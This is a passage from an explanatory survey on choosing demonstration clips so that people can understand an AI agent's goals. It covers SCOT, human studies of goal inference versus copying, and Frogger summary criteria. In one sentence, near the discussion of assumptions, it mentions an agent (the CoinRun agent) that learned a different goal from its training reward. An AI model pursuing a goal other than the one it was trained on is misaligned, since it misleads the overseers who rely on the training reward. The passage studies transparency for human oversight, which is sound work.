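The passenger in the example had only three candidates, but weights can take any value. If she considered every possible list of weights, no summary could narrow them to one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and call the size of this set a key issue when inferring a reward from behaviour. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this set the policy's *behavioural equivalence class* and choose demonstrations that identify the class instead of a single reward function.

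To describe the class, let μ(s, a) be the list of discounted feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results gives the Q-value of the action, written w · μ(s, a). If the agent chooses a when it could have chosen b, and its policy is optimal, then

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

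This inequality means only that the chosen action is worth at least as much as the alternative. It is called a *half-space constraint* because it divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and keeps one side. There is one constraint for every alternative action in every state, and the equivalence class is the set of weights that satisfy all of them.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The exit is in the top left corner, the cell next to it in the top row is grey, and the other cells are white. An agent that starts in the top right corner could reach the exit directly through the grey cell. Instead it goes down, along the bottom row and up, so its route consists of five white cells, counting the start and the exit. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this choice is optimal only if

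w_white (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w_white + γ w_grey + γ² w_white,

which simplifies to w_grey ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³) w_white, or w_grey ≤ 2.539 w_white. The weight on white cells also has to be zero or negative, because with a positive weight the agent would do better to stay in the grid and collect reward than to leave. These two constraints imply all the others. If a white cell costs 1, then, a grey cell must cost at least 2.539.

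A clip that starts in the top right corner shows the agent taking extra steps to avoid the grey cell, and reveals both constraints. Another clip of the same optimal policy might show the agent avoiding the grey cell on a route where this takes no extra steps. That clip would reveal only that grey is no better than white, so the agent might not care about colour at all.

### Covering the constraints with few clips

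Brown and Niekum's algorithm, *Set Cover Optimal Teaching* or SCOT, looks for a small set of demonstrations that reveals every constraint. Its name comes from the set cover problem, a standard puzzle in computer science: given many overlapping sets, find the fewest that together contain every item. Here the items are constraints, and each possible clip is a set of the constraints it reveals. The algorithm works as follows:

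1. Find the optimal policy for the true reward, and compute the feature totals μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Write down all the half-space constraints that define the equivalence class.
3. Remove every constraint that the others already imply.
4. Run the policy from each possible starting state to produce candidate clips, and work out which constraints each clip reveals.
5. Pick the clip that reveals the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

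An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes (2012) instead measured the volume of the set of weights that still fitted the clips, and chose clips to shrink it. Brown and Niekum show that this algorithm can stop too soon. If two actions are equally good in some state and the clips show both, the constraints force their values to be equal. The remaining weights then lie on a flat surface, which has no volume even though it may contain infinitely many rewards.

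Brown and Niekum compared the algorithms on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, using clips that each showed one state and action. SCOT chose about 17 clips on average and took less than a second. A learner that inferred a reward from these clips and acted on it made a wrong move in 0.7% of states. At its most thorough setting, the volume method took nearly three hours and averaged between eight and nine clips, and the learner made a wrong move in 18.6% of states. The low number of clips was a sign that the method had underestimated what the learner needed.

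SCOT keeps adding clips until it has covered everything, so it may choose more clips than a summary can hold. Lage and colleagues adapted it to stop when the summary is full and, if it finishes early, to fill the remaining places with random clips. Those places could instead go to more clips of the situations that separate the goals, which would suit a viewer who needs to see a trade-off more than once.

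Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest sufficient set. Strictly, that factor describes how many constraints a greedy algorithm covers with a fixed number of clips, as in a summary with a limited budget. To cover every constraint, a greedy algorithm can need more clips than the smallest possible set, by a factor that can grow with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

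### What remains undetermined

Even a perfect summary can't reveal the scale of the weights. Multiplying all of them by ten multiplies the value of every trajectory by ten and changes no decision, so the grid agent would act the same with weights of −1 and −3 as with −10 and −30. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies every constraint, because it makes all behaviour equally good. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) avoids both problems by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. A passenger loses nothing by this, because they only need to know how the car trades one thing against another.

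More importantly, the clips leave a range of trade-offs open. If a white cell carries a penalty of 1, the agent would take the same route from each cell of Brown and Niekum's grid whether the penalty for a grey cell were 3 or 300. If the way round the grey cell were two cells longer, an agent with a grey penalty of 3 would go straight through, because the total penalty would be about 4.5, compared with about 5.2 for the detour. With a grey penalty of 300, the agent would still go round. Someone who had watched every possible clip from the original grid couldn't predict which route the agent would take.

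Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They consider two environments with the same features and the same true reward, where trajectories in the second can differ in some way that no two trajectories in the first do. Some wrong reward will then fit everything a learner could find out in the first environment but fail in the second. For example, if the car's reward includes a weight on distance from cyclists and every clip comes from a motorway without cyclists, no number of clips will determine that weight.

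To fix this, they extend SCOT so that it first picks the environments that add the most new constraints, and then picks examples within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each, and set aside ten layouts to see whether the learned reward worked in unfamiliar places. The learner lost little or no reward there, while one given the same number of randomly chosen examples lost more. When the examples were demonstrations, the method needed only four to six layouts on average.

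The learners in these experiments were programs, so the results can't show how many road layouts a passenger could take in. But they support Huang and colleagues' decision to search across situations instead of looking for the best moments in one long drive.

Even in familiar situations, demonstrations also leave out how the agent ranks the options it rejects. As Larian and colleagues point out, an optimal demonstration shows only that the agent's choice beats the alternatives. A passenger who sees the car merge behind a lorry learns that it prefers this to cutting in or missing the exit. If the space behind the lorry then closes up, she may not know whether the car will cut in or miss the exit.

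### What the method takes for granted

Huang and colleagues assume that viewers know which features matter. They point out that a weighted sum is no real restriction, since features can be as complex as necessary. But a viewer can assign weights only to features she has thought of. Suppose the car keeps well away from motorcycles but not from other vehicles. A passenger who considers only time and distance might see it merge behind a motorcycle, conclude that it puts distance first, and wrongly expect the same behind a lorry. Huang and colleagues leave to future work how people and robots could agree on the features.

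They also assume that the car behaves optimally for its goal. If it merges behind because it misjudged the gap, the passenger may rule out the car's actual goal. Brown and Niekum's guarantee likewise depends on error-free demonstrations.

The candidates have to include the agent's true goal. Suppose the passenger considers only the time-first and distance-first goals, leaving out the balanced one. Under exact elimination, the two merging clips rule out both goals, which at least gives her reason to suspect that something is missing. Under down-weighting, both goals lose the same share of their weight, so each stays at the 1/2 it started with. These probabilities only compare the candidates with each other, so they don't show that both fit badly.

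A set of candidate goals that includes the true one may still be too coarse. If a fourth goal, slightly more cautious than the balanced one, leads to the same manoeuvres at both gaps, the passenger will still give each of these two goals a probability of 1/2 after seeing the two clips. She would also need to see a medium-sized gap, but nothing would lead an algorithm working from three candidates to include one. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related weakness in methods that sample possible beliefs once, at the start, and never resample as the viewer sees more examples. Their results can depend heavily on that first sample.

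Huang and colleagues apply Bayes' rule as if the passenger just happened to see each clip. If she knows that somebody chose the clips to teach her, she can infer more. Brown and Niekum built a learner that does this by checking, for each possible reward, whether a good teacher would have picked these examples to teach it. On a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer examples than a standard learner. A passenger might similarly reason that if the car would cut in at narrow gaps, the summary would have shown it doing so.

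Finally, whoever runs the algorithm must already know the agent's true goal, because the algorithm searches for examples that raise the probability of w*. This is reasonable for a manufacturer that set the weights itself and has checked that the car follows them. But an agent may have learned a different goal from the one it was trained on, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Entering the training reward as w* would then direct the search towards clips that make the wrong goal look likely, such as levels with the coin at the far right.

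## Allowing for how people infer goals from examples

Huang and colleagues found that one clip was enough to teach an exact reasoner the simulated car's goal. A real passenger couldn't use the clip in the same way, because there were 1,000 candidate goals (Huang, 2019, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*), far too many for her to compare with what she sees.

The passenger would also see only one manoeuvre. Someone who knew the exact weights could work out how the car responds to a tailgater even if the clip showed it merging, but a passenger who has watched one merge has no obvious way to do this. The single clip is optimal only for a viewer with abilities people lack, so choosing better clips requires a more realistic model of the viewer.

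### Models of an imperfect viewer

Huang and colleagues combined their two looser rules, elimination with a tolerance and down-weighting, with three distances, each of which stands for a different human limitation. Suppose the car merges behind a lorry and settles 15 metres back, while one of the wrong candidates would have settled 17 metres back:

| Distance | What the viewer compares | Does she notice the two metres? |
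|---|---|---|
| Reward | How much reward the car gives up, by the candidate's own weights | Yes if the candidate penalises closeness heavily, otherwise probably not |
| Physical path | How far apart the two cars would be on average | Probably not, whatever the weights |
| Strategy | Whether both cars would merge behind | No, and she wouldn't notice 60 metres either |

This makes five distinct models, since the two rules coincide for the strategy distance.

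One of the five down-weights candidates by lost reward, which leads to the same formula as *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a standard machine-learning method for inferring a reward from imperfect demonstrations. That method assumes that the demonstrator makes mistakes and the learner reasons correctly, whereas here the car drives perfectly and the viewer makes the mistakes.

Before recruiting anyone, Huang and colleagues tried every set of clips on every simulated viewer. Each viewer learned best from the set made for it, as intended. The sets based on physical distance also worked fairly well for the other viewers, which is useful if nobody knows which model is right. The exact viewer learned the goal perfectly from all the sets, including a random one. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the exact model is unrealistic, since what people learn probably depends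 on which examples they see.

### Testing the models on people

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant saw the clips chosen for one of six viewers, either the exact one or one of the five approximate ones. All the clips came from the same 21,216 motorway situations and showed a car with the same weights. At the end, participants had to identify the two things the car might have been trying to do, which were merging right and driving straight on. The researchers excluded the 30 who got this wrong, leaving 161.

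People can't write down five weights after watching a few clips. The researchers also didn't think people could demonstrate how the car would drive, because people find it easier to drive like themselves than like someone else. So the researchers used a recognition test. Participants saw six new situations, each with four possible paths, and picked the path that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each path matched.

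The six situations covered both strategies in each of the three informative classes: merging, following another car, and being tailgated. Each situation had four paths, two for each strategy, so a participant who knew the car would merge behind still had to choose between two ways of doing so. Passing the test therefore required more than knowing the general manoeuvre, although a participant could pass without being able to describe the car's goal.

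Each answer scored the participant's confidence if it was right, and minus that confidence if it was wrong. Someone who guessed every time with a confidence of 4 would average about −2, because three of the four paths are wrong. The charts of average scores run only from −2.5 to 1.5, and the highest possible score was 7, so even with the most successful clips, people were far from consistently choosing the right path with full confidence.

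The physical distance produced the best scores and the reward distance the worst, but the overall effect of distance was not statistically significant (p = .07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a candidate in mind when its path would have looked similar to the one shown, whatever reward it would have earned. They also think people notice differences within a strategy, such as whether a car merging behind another leaves a gap of inches or hangs well back.

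Eliminating candidates did very slightly better on average than only down-weighting them, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that people find it easier to remember what is still possible than to track many probabilities. The best model combined elimination with a tolerance on physical distance, and participants who saw its clips scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact model's single clip (p = 0.025).

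The p-value of 0.025 makes the result look stronger than it is, because the researchers picked the best of five models by its scores and then used the same scores to compare it with the exact model. A strict correction for choosing among five models would raise the p-value to 0.125. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, so the study gives some support to one model of imperfect viewers and almost none to the idea that any allowance for error helps.

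Across the groups, the number of clips had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03), so the winning model didn't succeed merely by showing more of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the quality of examples matters more than their quantity. But the groups differed in which clips they saw as well as how many, so we can't tell from the correlation whether a second clip of the same trade-off would have helped a particular viewer.

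### Comparison with random clips

A single clip is a weak baseline, because a passenger who received no summary would still see the car drive. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with clips from randomly chosen situations. They recruited 33 people and kept 28. Because many situations reveal nothing about the car's goals, they showed this group eight clips, the most that any other group had seen.

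According to Huang's thesis, 14,144 of the 21,216 situations (two-thirds) involve no interaction with the other car, so eight random clips include fewer than three informative ones on average. The best approximate model still didn't score significantly higher than the random clips (p = 0.23), and the exact model's clip seemed to do worse than those clips. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

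A random set of clips might be unusually good or bad by luck, so the researchers generated 1,000 sets, ranked them by how well they would teach the exact viewer, and used the middle one. But random clips had already taught the exact viewer perfectly in the simulations. If the middle set did too, at least half of the sets tied for first place, and the ranking couldn't show whether the chosen set was typical of what random clips would teach a person.

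### Seeing only one of two strategies

Scores for individual situations showed that participants tended to do well when they had seen a clip of the strategy that the car used in the test. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither, a problem that none of the models had predicted. Participants who had seen the car merge only in front, never behind, tended to expect it to merge in front every time.

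Huang and colleagues turned this into a count of *helpful* clips. A summary with two clips of merging in front and none of merging behind has a count of 2 for a test in which the car merges in front and −2 for one in which it merges behind. The count correlated strongly with the scores (r = 0.83). But the researchers devised it after seeing the results, and they calculated the correlation from group averages, which usually hide much of the variation between individuals.

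People who infer goals could also do worse after seeing one strategy. In the earlier example, a passenger thinks that the car may put time first, put distance first or balance the two. The car merges behind at the narrow gap, as it would under two of these goals, so before seeing any clips she gives the right prediction a probability of 2/3. A clip of the car merging ahead at a wide gap then rules out the distance-first goal, which is one of those two. Her probability for the right prediction falls to 1/2, although she has reasoned perfectly and is closer to knowing the true goal.

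A viewer who copied the clip would do even worse, because the only merge she saw was ahead of the other car. The tendency to expect the same strategy every time looks more like copying than like an even split between two remaining goals. But a drop in accuracy after one clip isn't enough to show that a viewer has stopped thinking about goals.

### Adding coverage

The obvious remedy is to show both strategies. Huang and colleagues added a bonus for coverage to their teaching objective, so that the algorithm now maximises

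P(w* | clips) + λ × (number of different strategies shown).

λ controls the bonus. It stays at 0 while another clip would noticeably raise the probability of the true goal, then switches to 1. So the algorithm first teaches the goal as well as it can, then adds clips of the missing strategies, using the viewer model to choose the best clip of each.

In the car example, the narrow and wide gaps would already satisfy both parts of the objective. The real simulator had two strategies in each of four classes of situation, eight in all. In one of those classes the other car doesn't affect the driving, so a summary that covers all eight includes some clips that show little about the car's trade-offs.

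Huang and colleagues tested coverage with another 63 people and kept the data from 53. Some saw clips from the best viewer model with coverage added. Others saw one random situation for each of the eight strategies. The researchers compared both groups' scores with those of the earlier groups who had seen the best model's clips or random clips without coverage.

The best viewer model with coverage had the highest score of the four and did significantly better than plain random clips (p = 0.049), while random clips with coverage did not (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence that both coverage and the viewer model are useful, but one p-value just below 0.05 and another above it don't establish that the two summaries with coverage differ from each other. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't correct the 0.049 for multiple tests, and the groups came from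 separate rounds of recruitment.

The paper reports F(1,107) = 1.82 and p = .07 for the overall benefit of coverage, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .18. The two numbers would agree if 1.82 were a t statistic, in which case F would be about 3.3. Huang's thesis repeats both the 1.82 and the .07. Either way, the overall benefit of coverage misses the usual significance threshold of .05.

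Six of the eight random clips with coverage also came from informative classes, compared with fewer than three in an average set of ordinary random clips. So even a clear benefit from coverage would not have shown whether people needed to see both strategies or just more situations in which the car had to make a choice.

Coverage is still a sensible precaution because it adds just a few clips and guards against the one mistake that seemed to leave viewers worse off than having no example. In their 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues say that their candidate models probably don't fully capture how people extrapolate. The original paper suggests that people may learn actions directly, consider features missing from the model, or reason in two stages. In two-stage reasoning, people would first decide which strategy the car will use and then imagine how the car will carry it out, so they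 would need an example of every strategy before they could begin.

### Summaries for viewers who copy

Lage and colleagues tested the possibility that people learn actions directly. They made some summaries for viewers who infer a reward function and others for viewers who copy the agent's actions, then checked what happened when a viewer got a summary made for the other kind of viewer.

Lage and colleagues' simulated copier links states by similarity and spreads the known actions along those links. Suppose a new traffic situation has a similarity of 0.8 to one in which the car braked and 0.2 to one in which it accelerated. If there are no other links, the copier gives braking a probability of 0.8 and predicts that the car will brake. To make a summary for the copier, the algorithm repeatedly adds the state and action that leave the copier with the fewest wrong predictions in other states.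 For the viewer who infers goals, the researchers used SCOT with a limit on the number of states.

They compared the two approaches in three simulated domains:

- A grid of 81 tiles in five colours. Each colour has its own reward, from −100 to 100, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can.
- A small Pac-Man maze with one food pellet and one ghost. The agent heads for the food while avoiding the ghost.
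- A simulator of HIV treatment. The agent sees six measurements of a patient's condition and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

Simulated viewers that copied the agent predicted its actions more accurately in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, while those that inferred its goals did better on the grid. A viewer that knows what each colour is worth can plan a route from any tile, but one that copies lacks the spatial information to do this. Regardless of which approach worked better in a domain, each simulated viewer generally did best with the summary made for it.

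Pac-Man and HIV treatment were exceptions. In Pac-Man, the viewer that inferred goals did about as well with the copier's summary as with its own. In HIV treatment, a copier given one of the summaries made for goal inference predicted many actions wrongly, but the policy it pieced together achieved nearly the same total reward as the agent's. Several treatments can evidently lead to similar results, so a viewer may get individual actions wrong and still have a good idea of how to match the agent's results.

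### What people did with the two kinds of summary

The human study used the grid and the HIV simulator. Lage and colleagues left out Pac-Man because people already have expectations about it, and disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements for the same reason. They recruited 147 people, and each saw one summary from one domain. After a quiz and three practice questions, participants predicted the agent's action in nine states that were not in the summary and explained how they had decided.

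The grid summaries contained 24 states and the HIV summaries 12. Participants who received a summary for copying saw separate states, while those who received one for goal inference saw short trajectories. The table shows how often they predicted the right action, next to the accuracy of the simulated viewers on the same nine questions, which Lage and colleagues give in an appendix:

| Domain and summary | Simulated copier | Simulated goal inference | People |
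|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, made for goal inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, made for copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, made for goal inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Guessing would give 25% on the HIV questions and 20% on the grid.

In the HIV domain, 78% of participants described some form of copying, such as looking for similar blood-test levels in the summary. Only one participant described reasoning about the treatment's goal. The summary designed for copying led to significantly better predictions, as the simulations had suggested it would for viewers who copy.

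On the grid, the two summaries worked equally well. There, 27% of participants described inferring a goal, for example by deciding that the agent was trying to reach blue tiles, and 15% described copying. The other explanations were too vague to classify. Participants who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described copying.

This doesn't prove that thinking about goals made people more accurate. The comparison involved only 20 people who inferred goals and 11 who copied, and they chose their own approach. People who paid closer attention may have been more likely to work out the goal and to explain it clearly afterwards. The summary designed for people who infer goals gave no advantage, even among those who described doing so.

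The choice of questions also exaggerated how much a mismatch reduced accuracy in one case. With the HIV summary made for goal inference, the simulated copier was right on 76% of all states outside the summary, but on only 33% of the nine test questions. Lage and colleagues had picked questions that would show a difference between matched and mismatched viewers. Such questions are useful for testing which model people resemble, but they don't show how much the wrong summary would reduce someone's accuracy in everyday use.

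### When viewers look at the wrong features

People did much worse than the matching simulated viewers, and their explanations suggest one reason. Some participants thought the agent on the grid was trying to reach the centre, although the instructions said that only colour mattered. In the HIV domain, some compared the heights of individual bars, while others compared the overall shape of the graphs.

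A viewer who considers the wrong features can reason carefully and still infer the wrong goal. If a few clips show a car moving towards the middle lane to keep away from a lorry, the viewer might conclude that the car is aiming for the middle lane. More clips of the same kind would strengthen the mistake. The viewer needs to see a clip with a lorry in a different lane, where avoiding the lorry and moving to the middle require different manoeuvres.

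Huang studied a related problem by simulating passengers who ignored either sudden changes of speed or unnecessary turning. These passengers could learn, at best, the correct trade-offs among the other four features. Clips chosen for a viewer who considers all five features taught them much less effectively. Huang suggests this is because the five features don't overlap, so a passenger who ignores one can't recover its effect from the others.

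Briefly introducing the relevant features before the clips begin might help, but when Lage and colleagues told participants that the grid agent responded only to colour, some still explained its behaviour by position. It would be safer to choose clips that also contradict the mistaken explanations viewers are likely to come up with. Whoever selects the clips has to find out what these are, for example by asking a few viewers before settling on the candidate goals.

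### What copying means for a summary of goals

A viewer who copies the actions in the examples may predict the car's merges correctly without understanding its trade-offs, and then have no basis for predicting what it will do at a roundabout. In the HIV study, most of the people who saw clips meant to reveal a reward function weren't trying to infer one. Lage and colleagues asked participants to predict the agent's actions but not to state its goal, so the study can't show which summary conveyed the goal better. People often want to know an agent's goal so they can predict its actions, and the study does show that a summary designed around goal inference can be worse at helping them do that.

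Lage and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar domains encourage copying. They also expected the HIV simulator to make goal inference harder because it is difficult to predict how each treatment will change the patient's measurements. Someone who can't predict an action's results will struggle to work out its purpose. Most passengers know roughly what happens when a car brakes or changes lanes, so they may be readier to infer a goal. But many participants in the driving study, who also knew this, still seemed to expect the car to repeat the one strategy they had seen.

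The same clips can often help both kinds of viewer. The car's two merges show its trade-off to a viewer who infers goals, and give a viewer who copies behaviour an example of each manoeuvre. If the two gaps look alike except for their width, the copier may also notice that the width made the car change its behaviour. Where one clip would be enough to identify the goal, a second clip showing the opposite strategy is probably more useful than one that slightly narrows the range of possible weights.

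### Choosing clips without knowing how the viewer reasons

Some summaries lose less of their effectiveness than others when the designer misjudges how the viewer will interpret them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) looked for such summaries in the same three domains, using only simulations. Their short paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, appeared a few months before its companion study with people.

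On the grid, summaries made for viewers who infer goals did not let viewers who copy behaviour reconstruct the policy well, and vice versa. In Pac-Man, summaries made for goal inference worked better for the copying viewer when their trajectories were two steps long than when they were longer. In the HIV simulator, trajectories of two or three steps worked better for that viewer than trajectories of four. Shorter trajectories probably helped because, with the same total number of states, they sample more separate parts of the agent's behaviour.

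In the HIV simulator, too, a summary made for copying worked relatively well for goal inference. The copier there treated more distant states as similar, so one example could stand for more of the states around it. This may have led the algorithm to spread its examples more widely, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

Very short clips are a disadvantage in driving, where a passenger may need several seconds to see why the car changed lanes. The simulated viewers received exact descriptions of each state, so they didn't have to work out what was happening on a screen. A designer could try using the shortest clips in which people can still follow the manoeuvre, and use the time saved to show another situation.

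If a designer can estimate how many viewers copy, ordinary averages can help with the choice. On all the HIV states outside the summaries shown to people, the summary made for copying gave the simulated copier 89% accuracy and the simulated goal inferrer 44%. The summary made for goal inference gave them 76% and 91%. If a proportion c of the audience copies, the first summary has the higher average when

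0.89c + 0.44(1 − c) > 0.76c + 0.91(1 − c),

which requires c to be above about 78%. This is almost exactly the share of participants who described copying in the HIV domain. A designer who didn't know the audience and wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose the summary made for goal inference, because its lower figure is 76% instead of 44%.

The calculation assumes that everyone matches one of the two simulated viewers, and the participants clearly did not. On the nine questions they answered, they did better with the summary made for copying. The example shows how to choose a summary once somebody has measured how real viewers perform with each one, and why knowing which way of reasoning is more common isn't enough to decide.

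### Adapting to what a viewer already expects

The choice of the next clip can also depend on what the viewer has understood so far. Lee, Admoni and Simmons take this approach in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The counterfactual is what the viewer would expect the robot to do, given her current idea of its goal. A clip is informative if the robot does something different.

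For example, a passenger who has seen the car merge ahead at a wide gap may expect it to merge ahead everywhere. A clip of the car merging behind at a narrow gap would surprise her, so it would correct her expectations more than a second clip of a wide gap. If she already expected the car to merge behind at narrow gaps, she would learn much less from the same clip.

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons extend this idea by asking viewers test questions between demonstrations. The system uses the answers to correct its estimate of what each viewer believes and to choose what to show next. A passenger who correctly predicts how the car will handle the narrow gap can move on to clips about tailgating, while one who gets it wrong can see another clip about gaps.

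A wrong answer may also reveal how someone learns. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that a robot should keep several models of how a person learns and update their probabilities as the person responds. They contrast this with Huang and colleagues' search for the one model that worked best across everyone.

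Suppose half of all passengers copy and half infer goals. After the clip of the wide gap, each passenger predicts what the car will do at the narrow one. Copiers say "merge ahead" 90% of the time, while those who infer goals are split evenly between the two remaining candidates. If a passenger says "merge ahead", the probability that she copies rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 64%.

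If she says "merge behind", it falls to about 17%. The next clips can then concentrate on coverage if she is probably a copier, or on ruling out goals if she seems to infer them. One answer isn't enough to be sure, so it would help to ask several questions about similar gaps.

In the simplest version of their method, Losey and O'Malley assume that a person's response reveals everything she currently believes, but a passenger who picks one of two manoeuvres reveals far less. They also assume that a person's way of learning stays the same throughout, though they say the method could allow for change. A passenger might well start by copying and begin to think about goals after a few clips, and her first answers would then become misleading.

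In one of the simulated tests of this approach, the robot was the learner. A simulated person pointed out a short screw, and the robot had to work out which other screws were short. Some people chose a screw near the boundary between short and long, while others chose a short one at random. A robot that considered both possibilities and updated its view of each person made fewer sorting mistakes than one that assumed everybody taught the same way. It still did better over time when it started with a wrong estimate of how common each method was.

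These simulations support the idea of adapting to individuals, but each simulated person used a method that the robot already knew about. Lage and colleagues couldn't classify many explanations as either copying or goal inference. A system with only these two models would have to assign viewers who gave these explanations to one or the other, and could become more confident in the wrong model with every answer.

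## Mixing common, rare and extreme moments

Huang and colleagues' method needs a list of candidate goals, which people often don't have. For example, a company that has just bought a delivery robot may have weeks of recordings but not know which goals to tell apart. The company can still choose clips by the kind of moment they show: what the robot does most often, what it rarely does, where it hesitates, and where it predicts the most or the least reward. Sequeira and Gervasio wrote formulas for these kinds of moment and tested the resulting summaries on people, mainly to find out whether viewers could judge an agent's skill.

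### Formulas for picking moments

The simplest criterion is visit frequency, n(s), the number of times the agent visits state s. The states with the highest counts are the common moments, and those with the lowest are the rare ones. Common moments show how the agent spends its time. A state can be rare because it is hard to reach, because the agent hardly explored it, or because the agent learned to avoid it after something very bad happened there. Only the last reason has much to do with the agent's goal, and a clip of the state doesn't show which reason applies.

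Certainty of action measures how consistently the agent behaves in a state. If n(s, a) is the number of times it took action a there, then π̂(a | s) = n(s, a)/n(s) is that action's share of the visits. With N possible actions, the measure is

evenness(s) = −Σ π̂(a | s) ln π̂(a | s) / ln N,

where the sum runs over the actions the agent has taken. An agent with four moves that always goes north scores 0. If it goes north half the time and east the other half, it scores 0.5, and if it uses all four moves equally, it scores 1. Sequeira and Gervasio counted states up to 0.1 as certain and those from 0.85 as uncertain.

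They suggest that an uncertain agent may need help or more training. But an agent may also choose two actions equally often because both serve its goal equally well. A car alone on a motorway, for example, might use two lanes equally often because its reward is the same in both. The counts in their study also included the training period, when the agents were trying out actions, so an agent could look uncertain in a state even if its final policy always took the same action there.

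Sequeira and Gervasio find local highs and lows using the value of a state, V(s), which is the highest Q-value among its actions. A state is a local high if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every state s′ known to follow it, and a local low if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for all of them. In the video game Frogger, a frog sitting on a log in front of a lilypad is at a high because it is about to collect a reward. When it lands, the next frog starts at the bottom of the screen, which is a low, so a clip of a low can begin with a success.

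Local highs come closest to showing a goal, and Sequeira and Gervasio describe them in an appendix as learned goals. However, a high means only that the agent expects to do no better in any of the states that come next. An agent that expects only losses still has highs, which are the states where it expects to lose least.

Their last criterion joins a low to a high by the likeliest path. The probability of a path is the product, over its steps, of the chance that the agent picks the action and the chance that this action leads to the next state:

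p(path) = π̂(a₁ | s₀) P̂(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × π̂(a₂ | s₁) P̂(s₂ | s₁, a₂) × …

Here P̂ is the transition probability estimated from the recordings. This formula uses a product where the paper prints a sum, because a sum can exceed 1 and so can't be a probability. For three steps with a probability of 0.9 each, the sum is 2.7 and the product is about 0.73.

When the agent could reach several highs, the method picks the one with the largest p × V, the probability of reaching it times its value. It picks a high worth 4,000 with probability 0.3, which scores 1,200, over one worth 1,000 with probability 0.9, which scores 900. The rule goes wrong when values are negative. If two highs are each worth −100, the one with probability 0.3 scores −30 and the one with probability 0.9 scores −90, so the rule picks the less likely path.

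Each kind of moment can bear on both goals and competence:

| Moment | What it may show about the goal | What it may show about competence |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Where the agent stays when it could go elsewhere | What it handles routinely, or where it gets held up |
| Rare | What it has learned to avoid | How it copes with unfamiliar states |
| Certain action | A firm preference, if other options were open | What it has learned well |
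| Uncertain action | Options that its goal doesn't distinguish | Where it needs more training |
| Local high | What it works towards, or its least bad refuge | Whether it can get there |
| Local low | What it tries to get away from | How it handles difficulty |
| Path from low to high | What it heads for | Whether it can overcome obstacles on the way |

A log of states and actions is enough to calculate frequency and certainty, but finding highs, lows and paths also requires the agent's value estimates, which a video doesn't contain. The counts are useful only if states recur. The Frogger agents met between 194 and 390 distinct states, because they saw only the nearest thing in each of four directions. Camera images from a delivery robot would hardly ever repeat exactly, so somebody would have to group similar ones before counting.

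Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, adapt the criteria to agents that use neural networks, again to help people assess competence. They read certainty directly from the network's action probabilities, so they no longer need to count visits. They also add a measure of how fast the agent's value estimate is rising or falling:

G(t) = sin(arctan(ρ dV/dt)),

with ρ set to 100. The sine and arctangent keep the result between −1 and 1. A clip of a steep rise could help a viewer guess the goal, because it shows what has just changed for the better. But the method first rescales all values so that the highest in the recordings is 1 and the lowest is 0. A refuge where the agent expects to lose slightly less than elsewhere can therefore get the same top score as a real success.

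### Three frogs and 11 kinds of summary

In Frogger, the player moves frogs one at a time across a road and then over a river, jumping from log to log, to reach the lilypads at the top of the screen. The player starts with three lives and loses one when a car hits the frog, when the frog falls into the river or drifts off the screen, or after 100 moves without completing a level. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, and the cars and logs then speed up.

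Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents. The *optimised* agent earned 5,000 for each lilypad and lost 200 for each death, 300 for running out of lives and 1 for every step. The *high-vision* agent had the same rewards but saw cars from much further away, which made it too cautious on the road. The *fear-water* agent had the optimised agent's eyesight but lost 10,000 for drowning. It also started training with all its Q-values at 0, while the others started at 5,000, so it had less reason to explore. After training, each agent played 2,000 test games:

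| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The researchers made 11 kinds of summary. Six contained four clips of a single kind: highs, lows, certain actions, uncertain actions, common states or rare states. Three combined two opposite kinds, with two clips of each. One contained one clip of each of the six kinds, and the last was a continuous run from a low to a high. The clips lasted about five seconds each, and the continuous run could be up to four times as long.

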